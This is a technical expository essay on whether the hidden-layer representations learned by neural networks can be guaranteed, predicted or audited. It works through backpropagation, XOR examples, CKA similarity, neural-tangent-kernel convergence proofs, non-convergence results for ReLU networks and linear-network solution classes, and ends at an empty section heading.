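# Whether the Learned Internal Representations of Neural Networks Can Be Guaranteed, Predicted or Audited

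## What hidden layers learn, and what it means to guarantee, predict or audit it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs another list of numbers. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Each input produces a pattern of values, or activations, across the hidden units. The network's representation is the collection of these patterns for all inputs.

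Engineers train a network by supplying example inputs with the correct outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. Nobody specifies the values in the hidden layers, which end up being whatever helped produce those outputs. We can therefore ask whether any theorem guarantees what training will put there, whether anyone can predict it in advance, and whether anyone can audit it afterwards by examining the trained network. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

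### How training sets the weights

In a network with one hidden layer and one output, hidden unit $j$ computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, $h_j = \varphi(z_j)$. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, $y = \sum_j v_j h_j + c$. Training can change $w$, $v$, $b$ and $c$. In the 1980s $\varphi$ was usually the logistic function, a smooth step from 0 to 1. A common choice now is ReLU, $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

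The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. With a target $t_n$ for each example $n$, the squared-error loss is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n (y_n - t_n)^2.$$

Gradient descent finds the slope of $E$ with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step downhill, and repeats. Backpropagation is an efficient way to get the slopes: one pass forward through the layers to compute the outputs, then one pass backward, using the chain rule from calculus to trace the error to each weight. For this network it gives

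$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial v_j} = \sum_n (y_n - t_n)\,h_{j,n}, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \sum_n (y_n - t_n)\,v_j\,\varphi'(z_{j,n})\,x_{i,n}.$$

The target appears in both formulas, each time next to $y$. No term compares $h_j$ with a correct value, because the data contain no correct value for it. A hidden unit receives only the output's error multiplied by its own outgoing weight $v_j$, which began as a random number. The sign of that number therefore determines which way a given error pushes the hidden unit.

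### The two texts of 1986

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented backpropagation as a way to train hidden units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". One of their networks stored the facts of two identically structured family trees, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people, so nothing in it marked nationality or age. They trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and then examined the six hidden units that received the person's name. Although the training did not specify what these units should encode, one mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The network also got the four left-out facts right.

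*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams from the same year, gives a fuller account with many more small experiments. It explains why the starting weights must be random. If all the weights began equal, every hidden unit would receive the same error signal, and the units would stay identical. Small random starting weights prevent this, but they also introduce chance into the result, because a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a run) gives a different starting point.

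Both texts acknowledge that they have no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the lowest possible loss. A local minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss, though a distant setting may be better. A global minimum has the lowest loss the network can reach. Gradient descent takes only small downhill steps, so it can stop at either. Rumelhart and colleagues note that with linear units and no hidden layer, the loss surface is a bowl with one minimum, which sufficiently small steps are sure to reach. This guarantee does not hold for networks with hidden units.

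Their standard test was exclusive-or (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network needs hidden units to compute it. They trained networks on XOR "hundreds of times", and two runs got stuck. Both used two hidden units with no direct connections from input to output, and both stopped at the same local minimum, with the right answer for two of the four inputs and 0.5 for the other two. In the run they printed, the network had been trained on each pattern 6,587 times, and further training only made its weights larger. Doubling the learning rate (step size) got the network out of this minimum. They gave no exact count of runs and said they did not know how common such minima are, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

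Binary addition went much worse. About half the runs failed when a network with two hidden units was trained to add a pair of two-bit numbers. One hidden unit fed into the other, so the two were not interchangeable, and if the wrong one handled the low-order digit, the network lost a carry and gave 4 for 3 + 3. Adding one more hidden unit fixed the problem in every run. In the *Nature* letter, Rumelhart and colleagues similarly report that they had met poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and that a few more connections open paths around the barriers.

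This was experience with small tasks, and the three authors presented it as such. They acknowledge in the letter that gradient descent "is not guaranteed to find a global minimum", and they make the same admission in the chapter's conclusion, though the abstract of an earlier technical-report version (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) calls the problem "not serious". Later convergence theorems guarantee the lowest loss for some networks under added assumptions.

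### The same answers from different hidden codes

Even if such a theorem covered XOR, it would not determine what the hidden layer contains. Here are two hand-built ReLU networks, each with two hidden units.

- Network A: $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$, $y = h_1 + h_2$.
- Network B: $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, $y = h_1 - 2h_2$.

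| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Target | A: hidden code | A: output | B: hidden code | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |

Both networks have a loss of exactly zero, so both are at a global minimum. Network A gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) codes at right angles to each other but gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same code, so its hidden layer shows which input was on when only one was, but doesn't distinguish "neither" from "both". Network B gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same code and keeps (0, 0) and (1, 1) apart, so its hidden layer shows how many inputs were on but not which.

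The difference also affects outputs for inputs outside the table. At (0.5, 0.5), where the training data don't specify an output, A gives 0 and B gives 1. Someone who had tested only the four listed inputs could not have predicted this.

The loss can also change while the representation stays the same. If A keeps its hidden layer but its output becomes $y = h_1 - h_2$, the network outputs −1 where it should output 1, and the loss rises from 0 to 2.

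Hand-built networks show only that two codes are possible, but training has also produced different codes for the same task. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to tell a block letter T from a block letter C in any position and at any quarter-turn. All the hidden units shared one set of weights, applied to different 3 × 3 patches of the image, so the learned code was a single small pattern that could be inspected directly. Different runs produced different patterns, all of which solved the task. One detected the protruding stem of the T, another a vertical bar, and a third diagonal bars. In the most common type, every hidden unit was on unless part of a letter covered its patch. A T is less compact than a C, so it switched off 21 units instead of 20, and the network used that one-unit difference to tell the letters apart.

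### Comparing two representations

Comparing the weights of two networks does not show whether they have learned different representations. Swapping the two hidden units of network A, along with each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, all of which are the same network for practical purposes, so comparing "unit 3" in one network with "unit 3" in another is meaningless.

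Reordering also shows why the loss surface of a network with hidden units is not a bowl. Network A and its swapped copy both have zero loss, so in a bowl the point midway between them would have zero loss too. But averaging their weights cancels the incoming weights, leaving a network that outputs 0 for every input and has a loss of 1.

The usual way round the ordering problem is to compare how each network relates its inputs to one another. Put the hidden codes for $n$ inputs in a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. The representational similarity matrix is $XX^\top$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the codes for inputs $i$ and $j$, a measure of how alike the network makes them. Reordering the units leaves this matrix unchanged, and so does rotating the whole set of codes. With the four inputs in the order of the table, the matrices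 for A and B are

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&2\\ 0&1&1&2\\ 0&2&2&5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The disagreement over (0, 1) and (1, 0) appears in the two middle entries, which are 0 in one matrix and 1 in the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a way to boil such a comparison down to one number, centered kernel alignment (CKA). First subtract from each column its average, so that a constant offset in a unit does not count. For the centred matrices $X$ and $Y$ of two networks, linear CKA is then

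$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. This equals the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity matrices, and it runs from 0 to 1. CKA has become one of the most widely used measures for such comparisons, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Network A scores 1 against its own swapped copy. Against network B it scores $0.125/(1.118 \times 2.562)$, or about 0.044, although the two agree on every output in the table.

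Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure of similarity between representations should ignore only rotations and overall changes of scale. Some earlier measures ignored every invertible linear transformation, which the next layer's weights could undo. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are example inputs, because any two representations whose codes are linearly independent then get the same score. They add that gradient descent responds to the scales of different directions, so those scales carry information.

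Multiplying $h_1$ in network A by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged on every possible input, yet the new network's CKA with the original is only about 0.75. A CKA below 1 therefore does not show that two networks behave differently. A score of 1 means that the two sets of codes have the same geometry, up to overall scale, on the inputs used.

### Guarantee, prediction and audit

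A guarantee is a theorem, with stated assumptions, about what training will produce. It covers every run that meets the assumptions, including runs nobody has carried out. However, the theorem may be about something other than the hidden code. For example, a proof that training on XOR always reaches zero loss would hold even if half of all runs ended at network A and half at network B. We could not use it to predict which hidden code a run would learn, and we would still have to examine each trained network.

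A prediction is a claim about a network's representation that someone derives before examining that network. It can be right without a theorem behind it, and even if nobody ever examines the network, but it can also be wrong. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to copy a pattern with one of eight units switched on, through a bottleneck of three hidden units. Three on-off units have eight possible states, so they expected a binary code with a different state for each pattern. Training often produced such a code, but in the run they published, four of the eight codes included a hidden unit at the intermediate value 0.5, and the network still copied the patterns correctly.

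An audit investigates one trained network to establish what it has learned, and it can succeed even when nobody predicted the answer. The clearest early example is a network that detects whether a string of six binary digits is symmetric about its centre. Rumelhart and colleagues were surprised that two hidden units were enough, and only afterwards worked out how the network did it. In the version printed in *Nature*, each hidden unit gives mirror-image positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetric string add up to zero. Both hidden units have negative biases, so they stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, turns on. The weights on either side of the centre have sizes of about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of roughly 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-strings has a different total that only its mirror image can cancel. For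 any other string, one hidden unit turns on and shuts off the output unit. This explains how the network handles all 64 inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained from a different random seed would learn the same solution.

Such success was not typical even then. More often, Rumelhart and colleagues report, the hidden units "are not readily interpreted", especially when the network has more of them than the task requires, because the information lies in the pattern across all the units rather than in any single one. Researchers later showed, by enumerating them, that even a single trained XOR network can admit several explanations. Extra hidden units also fixed the failed addition runs, so in these small experiments the change that made training reliably reach a low loss tended to make the result harder to interpret. Sometimes, though, a network left its extra units unused, which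 led Rumelhart and colleagues to notice that a simpler solution existed.

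## Theorems on whether training reaches the best solution

Rumelhart and colleagues had no theorem guaranteeing that training would reach the lowest loss. Mathematicians have since proved both encouraging and discouraging results, which are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the network, the data and the training procedure. Most of these results concern the loss and do not establish what the hidden layers contain.

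### A three-unit network and a linear network

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with any number of inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights gives the correct output for every example in a given list. No known method is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

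The proof encodes another hard problem as a training set. Given some objects and a list of groups of them, the problem is to colour every object red or blue so that no group is all one colour. In the case where the output is 1 only if both hidden units are on, each object gets its own input.

- The example with every input off has target 1.
- Each example with a single input on has target 0.
- Each group becomes an example with its members' inputs on and target 1.

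If a network fits these examples, every single-object example turns off at least one hidden unit. Each object can then be coloured red if its example turns off the first unit, and blue otherwise. If every object in a group were red, each one's weight would be negative enough to turn off the first unit by itself, so all of them together would also turn it off, and the network would get the group's example wrong. A network that fits the data therefore gives a valid colouring. A valid colouring also gives weights that fit the data, so fitting the data is at least as hard as finding the colouring. Blum and Rivest added a few more examples to exclude other output rules.

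This result covers the worst possible data and a network that has two hidden units regardless of how many inputs it has. A larger network might fit the same data easily. In the 1986 addition experiments, adding one hidden unit fixed every failed run.

*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proves a much more favorable result for networks without nonlinearity. It assumes one hidden layer of linear units, squared-error loss, and data without certain degeneracies (such as one input being an exact linear combination of others). Under these assumptions, every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle, from which the loss decreases in some direction.

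The smallest example has one input fixed at 1, a target of 1, and two weights, so the output is $ab$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is a global minimum, and $a = b = 0$ is a saddle. Training can end at the saddle if it starts with exactly $a = -b$, but the probability of this is zero when the starting weights are random.

The linear theorem also nearly determines what the hidden layer represents. At every global minimum, a hidden layer of $p$ units encodes the $p$ leading principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the best linear prediction of the targets, up to an invertible linear transformation. But a linear network can't compute XOR, however many layers it has.

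### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

Proofs for nonlinear networks arrived around 2018, and they rely on very wide hidden layers. Take a network with $m$ hidden units and output

$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x).$$

For $n$ training examples, let $r_i = y_i - t_i$ be the error on example $i$. Let $J$ be the matrix whose row $i$ contains the slope of $y_i$ with respect to every weight. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate $-J^\top r$, so the errors change at the rate

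$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Kr, \qquad K = JJ^\top.$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named $K$ the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in their paper *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much training on example $j$ changes the output for example $i$. The loss $E = \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ then obeys

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -r^\top K r \le -2\lambda_{\min}(K)\,E,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, its weakest response to any pattern of errors. If this eigenvalue never drops below some $\lambda > 0$, then $E(t) \le e^{-2\lambda t}E(0)$, and the loss goes to zero exponentially fast.

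So the proof has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ starts positive and stays positive. The first part is easier to prove. $K$ averages over $m$ random hidden units, so in a wide network it starts close to a fixed matrix. For ReLU, the smallest eigenvalue of this fixed matrix is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

For the rest of training, the key fact is that the weights hardly need to move:

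1. While the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda$, the errors shrink exponentially. The total distance that the whole list of weights travels is then at most $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(K)}\,\lVert r(0)\rVert/\lambda$, with $\lambda_{\max}$ taken as an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. This number does not grow with $m$.
2. With $m$ units sharing that distance, each unit's weights typically move by about $1/\sqrt m$.
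3. The output still changes by as much as it needs to. Each unit's term in the sum changes by about $1/\sqrt m \times 1/\sqrt m = 1/m$, and $m$ such changes in the same direction add up to something of order 1.
4. $K$ depends on the weights of the individual units. Those have barely moved, so $K$ has barely moved either.

The claims that $K$ stays steady and that the units move little depend on each other, so the proof avoids circularity by contradiction. Suppose there is a first moment at which the smallest eigenvalue has fallen to half its starting value. Until then the loss falls exponentially, so each unit moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$. If $m$ is large enough, movements that small cannot halve the eigenvalue, so there is no such moment.

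Once $J$ is practically constant, the outputs are a linear function of the weights. The loss surface near the start is then a bowl like the one Rumelhart and colleagues knew from networks without hidden units, but with a flat bottom because there are more weights than examples. The full surface is still non-convex, but training stays near the start. The loss at the bottom is exactly zero for any targets, even random ones, because when $K$ is invertible, any desired change in the outputs can be produced by changing the weights.

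*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2019) extended the approach to deep ReLU networks and to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random subset of the examples at each step.

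The obvious weakness of these theorems is the width they require. Du and colleagues needed $m$ to grow as $n^6$, which is $10^{18}$ hidden units for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. Later proofs need far less. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement for networks with ordinary scaling at $n^{5/3}$ for one hidden layer and $n^2$ for deep networks. For 1,000 examples, that is about 100,000 units for one hidden layer and a million for deep networks, again ignoring constants.

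### Lazy training

The same argument that proves the loss goes to zero also shows that the hidden layer stays almost unchanged. In a network with $m$ hidden units, each hidden activation moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, or roughly a thousandth when $m$ is a million. The CKA between the hidden layer before and after training approaches 1 as the network widens. So in a sense these theorems predict the representation, which keeps the geometry it had under the random starting weights. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that in a related infinite-width limit, the representation doesn't depend on the training targets. Results like these can't explain the 1986 family-tree network, whose hidden units came to encode nationality and generation.

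*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) called this behaviour lazy training and showed that it comes from scale and does not require a wide network. For example, suppose the two-weight network has hidden value $b$ and output $ab$, and training must raise the output by 1.

| Start | Target | End | Change in the hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = b = 10$, output 100 | 101 | $a = b \approx 10.05$ | up 0.5% |
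| $a = b = 0.1$, output 0.01 | 1.01 | $a = b \approx 1.005$ | about ten times larger |

Both runs reach zero loss, but only the second changes the hidden value much. Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when trained lazily, and concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain deep learning's success on hard tasks.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the size of the starting weights determines the training regime in networks with one hidden layer. Very large starting weights give lazy training. With very small ones, the loss repeatedly plateaus and then drops suddenly as the network learns one feature at a time. The paper gives a method for predicting these drops, but no one has yet proved in general that it matches gradient descent in the limit of small starting weights.

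### Convergence when the hidden layers do change

In *Tensor Programs IV*, Yang and Hu (2021) worked out which ways of scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width let an infinitely wide network learn features. The scaling they recommend, the maximal update parametrization (μP), starts the output weights much smaller than usual and uses larger learning rates in the hidden layers. The change in every hidden layer during training then does not shrink to zero as the network widens.

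Convergence is harder to prove here because $K$ changes during training. Earlier work on another feature-learning limit, the mean-field limit, had proved global convergence for networks with two or three layers, but in that limit the features of much deeper networks collapse to zero. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under μP, at any depth, the hidden codes of the training examples stay linearly independent throughout training, so no example's code is a weighted sum of the others'.

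Because of this independence, training can stop only at a global minimum. Each training step changes the output weights by a sum of the last hidden layer's codes, each multiplied by the error signal for its example. If training has stopped, this sum must be zero. Since the codes are linearly independent, that is possible only if every error signal is zero, which means the network is at a global minimum.

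The theorem requires an infinitely wide network and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. In addition, no two pairs of inputs that share a member may have dot products of the same size. The theorem applies only *if* training converges, and it gives no rate of convergence. Chen and colleagues tested networks of up to 4,096 units per layer, trained on ten images. The features changed substantially and stayed diverse under μP, but stayed near their starting values under the usual scaling. Linear independence is a weak constraint on what the features encode, because it prevents codes from collapsing onto one another but does not otherwise restrict their geometry.

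Two results from 2026 apply to networks of finite width. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK* (Wang, 2026) covers a broad family of networks, including a standard form of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The activation functions must again be smooth (GELU and tanh qualify), and one layer must have more units than the number of examples times the number of outputs. No model trained on billions of examples meets that second condition. Under these conditions, gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero, from almost every starting point if the learning rate is small enough.

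A small slope does not guarantee a small loss. If the loss is averaged over $N$ examples and the slope has size $\varepsilon$, Wang's inequality gives a loss of at most $N\varepsilon^2/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK at the current weights. Wang proves that $\mu$ is positive at every step but gives no positive lower bound for it, so the inequality may be useless in practice. Wang also states that every stationary point outside a set of weights with zero volume is a global minimum. Training avoids that set at every step, but the point it approaches could still lie inside the set.

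Tsipory and colleagues added random noise to the training, along with a gentle pull of the weights towards zero. They balanced the two so that, without any data, the weights would keep their starting distribution. They then showed that something very unlikely at the start, such as a tiny NTK eigenvalue, stays unlikely throughout training, even if the weights move far from their starting values. The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor above zero, and some floor is unavoidable because the noise never stops. The required width grows roughly as $n^2$ for one hidden layer and $n^3$ for deep networks, which is worse than in the proofs that rely on lazy training. In their experiments on a network with one hidden layer, $J$ moved a long way from its starting direction under noisy training. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out lazy training.

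### When ReLU networks miss every global minimum

By contrast, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) proved a negative result in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. For a sequence of ever larger ReLU networks with random starting weights and distinct inputs from a bounded range, the probability tends to one that the loss stays strictly above the lowest reachable value at every step of training. The theorem covers SGD, Adam (a variant that adapts the step size for each weight) and several other methods. It holds for any sequence of learning rates, so changing the learning rate, which freed the stuck XOR network in 1986, would not work here.

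The cause is inactive neurons. A hidden unit in the first layer is inactive if its weighted input $z$ is negative for every possible input in the range. The unit's output $h$ and the ReLU slope $\varphi'(z)$ are then both zero. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights contains the factor $\varphi'(z)$ and the gradient for its outgoing weight contains the factor $h$, so both gradients are zero on every example. Training is therefore guaranteed never to change the unit's weights, and the unit stays inactive.

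Some units will start out inactive on every input by chance. Suppose the network takes a single input between 0 and 1, and each unit's weight $w$ and bias $b$ are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero. A unit is inactive on every input if $b < 0$ and $w + b < 0$, which has probability 3/8. A layer of ten such units has at least three inactive ones 79% of the time, and a layer of fifty has fewer than three only about three times in 100 million.

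Do and colleagues then show that a network with three inactive units cannot do as well as the same network with all its units available. For one hidden layer this is easy to check. Suppose the network with the inactive units has mean squared error $L > 0$ on $M$ examples. At least one example has a squared error of $L$ or more. Three ReLU units can form a narrow spike,

$$\mathrm{relu}(s+1) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s) + \mathrm{relu}(s-1),$$

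which equals 1 at $s = 0$ and 0 wherever $|s| \ge 1$. If the three units were free to change, they could place such a spike on the worst example and correct it without affecting the others, lowering the loss by at least $L/M$. Training can never make this improvement, because the three units are frozen.

The argument works only if $L$ is above zero, because if the remaining units can already fit every example, there is no error left to correct. Do and colleagues therefore assume that the lowest loss the network can reach is positive, with probability tending to one as the network grows.

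This assumption keeps the theorem from contradicting Du and Allen-Zhu, who also studied ReLU networks with random starting weights. In their theorems the number of examples is fixed and the network is far wider than that number. The lowest loss is then zero, since one hidden layer with three units per example could fit all the examples by putting a spike at each one. Such a network can lose three eighths of its units at the start and still have plenty left. The lowest loss can stay positive as such a layer widens only if the number of examples also grows. Chen and Wang avoid the problem differently. Their assumptions exclude activation functions with a flat stretch, so a unit's gradient can't vanish over a whole range of inputs.

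Missing the global minimum may matter very little. With a million examples, the spike argument establishes an improvement of only one part in a million. Do and colleagues stress that their theorem does not mean that training fails. Training may well reach a loss close to the best one, and if it does, they argue, its success must be explained by convergence to good but suboptimal losses.

The width at which the theorem starts to apply also depends heavily on the number of inputs. With 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and the same kind of random start, the probability that a given first-layer unit is inactive over the whole range is below $10^{-19}$, so no layer of feasible width would contain three such units. However, a unit that is inactive on all the training examples is also frozen, and such units can be much more common when the examples fill only a small part of the range.

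A companion paper, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025), drops the assumption that the lowest loss is positive. It concerns the expected loss on the whole data distribution, for any activation function with a flat stretch, and assumes that the best prediction depends on the input. Every fully connected network with at least one hidden layer then has some chance of never approaching the best loss, because a whole layer may start out inactive, which leaves the network with the same output for every input. A wider layer is less likely to start out entirely inactive, so this result is compatible with the theorems for wide networks, which allow a small probability of failure. As networks of limited width get deeper, the probability of failure tends to one. For networks of ordinary depth, the authors call their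 conclusion "rather weak" because it does not indicate how large that probability is.

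## Theorems on whether the task fixes the hidden representation

Linear networks have no poor local minima, but they can reach the lowest loss with many different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described all the lowest-loss solutions of a linear network with one hidden layer and worked out how far the data determine the hidden representation. Their analysis assumes that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output.

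### Two linear networks with the same function

Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden code, then multiplies the code by $W_2$ to get the output. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets (2, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is zero whenever $W_2W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here are two solutions.

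- Solution 1: $W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$
- Solution 2: $W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, $W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$

The hidden codes of the two inputs are the columns of $W_1$. They are at right angles in solution 1 and 45 degrees apart in solution 2, so the similarity matrices $K = W_1^\top W_1$ differ:

$$K_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

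Unlike the XOR networks A and B, which gave different outputs at (0.5, 0.5), these two networks give the same output on every possible input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

There are infinitely many more solutions. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ without changing the function. Unless $Q$ is a rotation, this usually changes the similarity matrix.

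### How a penalty on large weights chooses between them

Developers often add a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 6 for solution 1 and 12 for solution 2, so the penalty favours solution 1.

No solution has a sum of squared weights below 6. The diagonal entries of $W_2W_1$ add up to 3, and they also add up to the sum of the products of each entry of $W_2$ with the corresponding entry of $W_1^\top$. Since $ab \le \tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$, the sum of these products is at most half the sum of the squared weights, so the squared weights add up to at least 6. They add up to exactly 6 only if $W_2 = W_1^\top$. In that case $K = W_1^\top W_1 = W_2W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, so every solution with the smallest weights has the same similarity matrix as solution 1.

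The penalty makes the network slightly less accurate. If we add $\lambda/2$ times the sum of squared weights to the squared-error loss, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the best network computes $\mathrm{diag}(2-\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, and its $K$ is the same matrix.

Small starting weights can have a similar effect without any penalty. When gradient descent takes very small steps, $W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. This matrix is zero for solution 1, but for solution 2 it is

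$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&5\\5&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the starting weights are tiny, it starts near zero, so training can't end at solution 2. With larger starting weights, the final representation depends on the seed. The theorems of Braun and colleagues describe the solutions that exist and assume no particular learning algorithm, so connecting them to training requires a separate argument like this one.

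### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues sort the lowest-loss solutions by what else they minimise. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and $\lVert M\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $M$.

| Class | Quantity it minimises among lowest-loss solutions | Hidden similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | none | nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, the size of the overall map | nearly arbitrary |
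| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, hidden activity plus output weights | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, all the weights | unique |

The first two classes differ only in how they treat input directions that never occur in training. If the training data contained only (1, 0), a general solution could give any output for (0, 1), but a least-squares solution would give zero. The least-squares requirement therefore adds no constraint on the hidden codes of the training inputs. These codes must still preserve the information needed for the targets, and the output weights must be able to cancel any irrelevant information.

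Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom a task can leave the hidden representation. They trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable) and found a lowest-loss solution whose hidden activations, plotted together, form a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these activations has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy.

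In the last two classes, the data determine the hidden codes up to rotation or reflection, so the similarity matrix is unique. In the hierarchy task, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar codes in the solution with minimum representation norm. In the solution with minimum weight norm, the similarity matrix also depends on how similar the inputs are.

The two classes coincide in our 2 × 2 example, but they differ if we lengthen the second input to (0, 4) and keep the same function. The similarity matrix is then $\mathrm{diag}(2,4)$ for minimum representation norm and $\mathrm{diag}(2,16)$ for minimum weight norm. So to predict the representation, we need to know both the task and which quantity training minimises.

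### Which kinds of robustness constrain the hidden layer

Braun and colleagues examined mathematically whether properties such as generalizing well or coping with noise require a network to have a representation suited to its task. They found that only one of the three properties they considered does.

Low error on new data does not constrain the representation in this way. The network's outputs depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, and the best product for a second dataset can still be split between the two layers in many ways.

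Robustness to input noise does not fix the hidden representation either. Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every input value raises the expected squared-error loss by an amount proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$. In the 2 × 2 example, the increase is $5\sigma^2$ for both solutions. Least-squares solutions minimise this increase, but their hidden codes are nearly arbitrary.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in $W_2$ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in $W_1$ does more damage when the output weights are large. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the expected loss by $6\sigma^2 + 4\sigma^4$ for solution 1 and $12\sigma^2 + 4\sigma^4$ for solution 2. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimise the expected loss, so a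 network that is as robust as possible to weight noise must have the task-specific representation. But ordinary training does not necessarily optimise for this robustness, which the paper treats as a possible bias of training rather than a general law.

The freedom in the hidden layer also affects attempts to decode it. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder (a weighted sum of hidden activations that recovers the targets) to the initial hidden layer of a linear network, then moved the network through a series of solutions with the same outputs on the training data. The decoder soon failed, although the network still gave the right answers. When they compared the hidden layers of two networks, how well one layer could predict the other depended more on the class of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

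### Networks with nonlinear units

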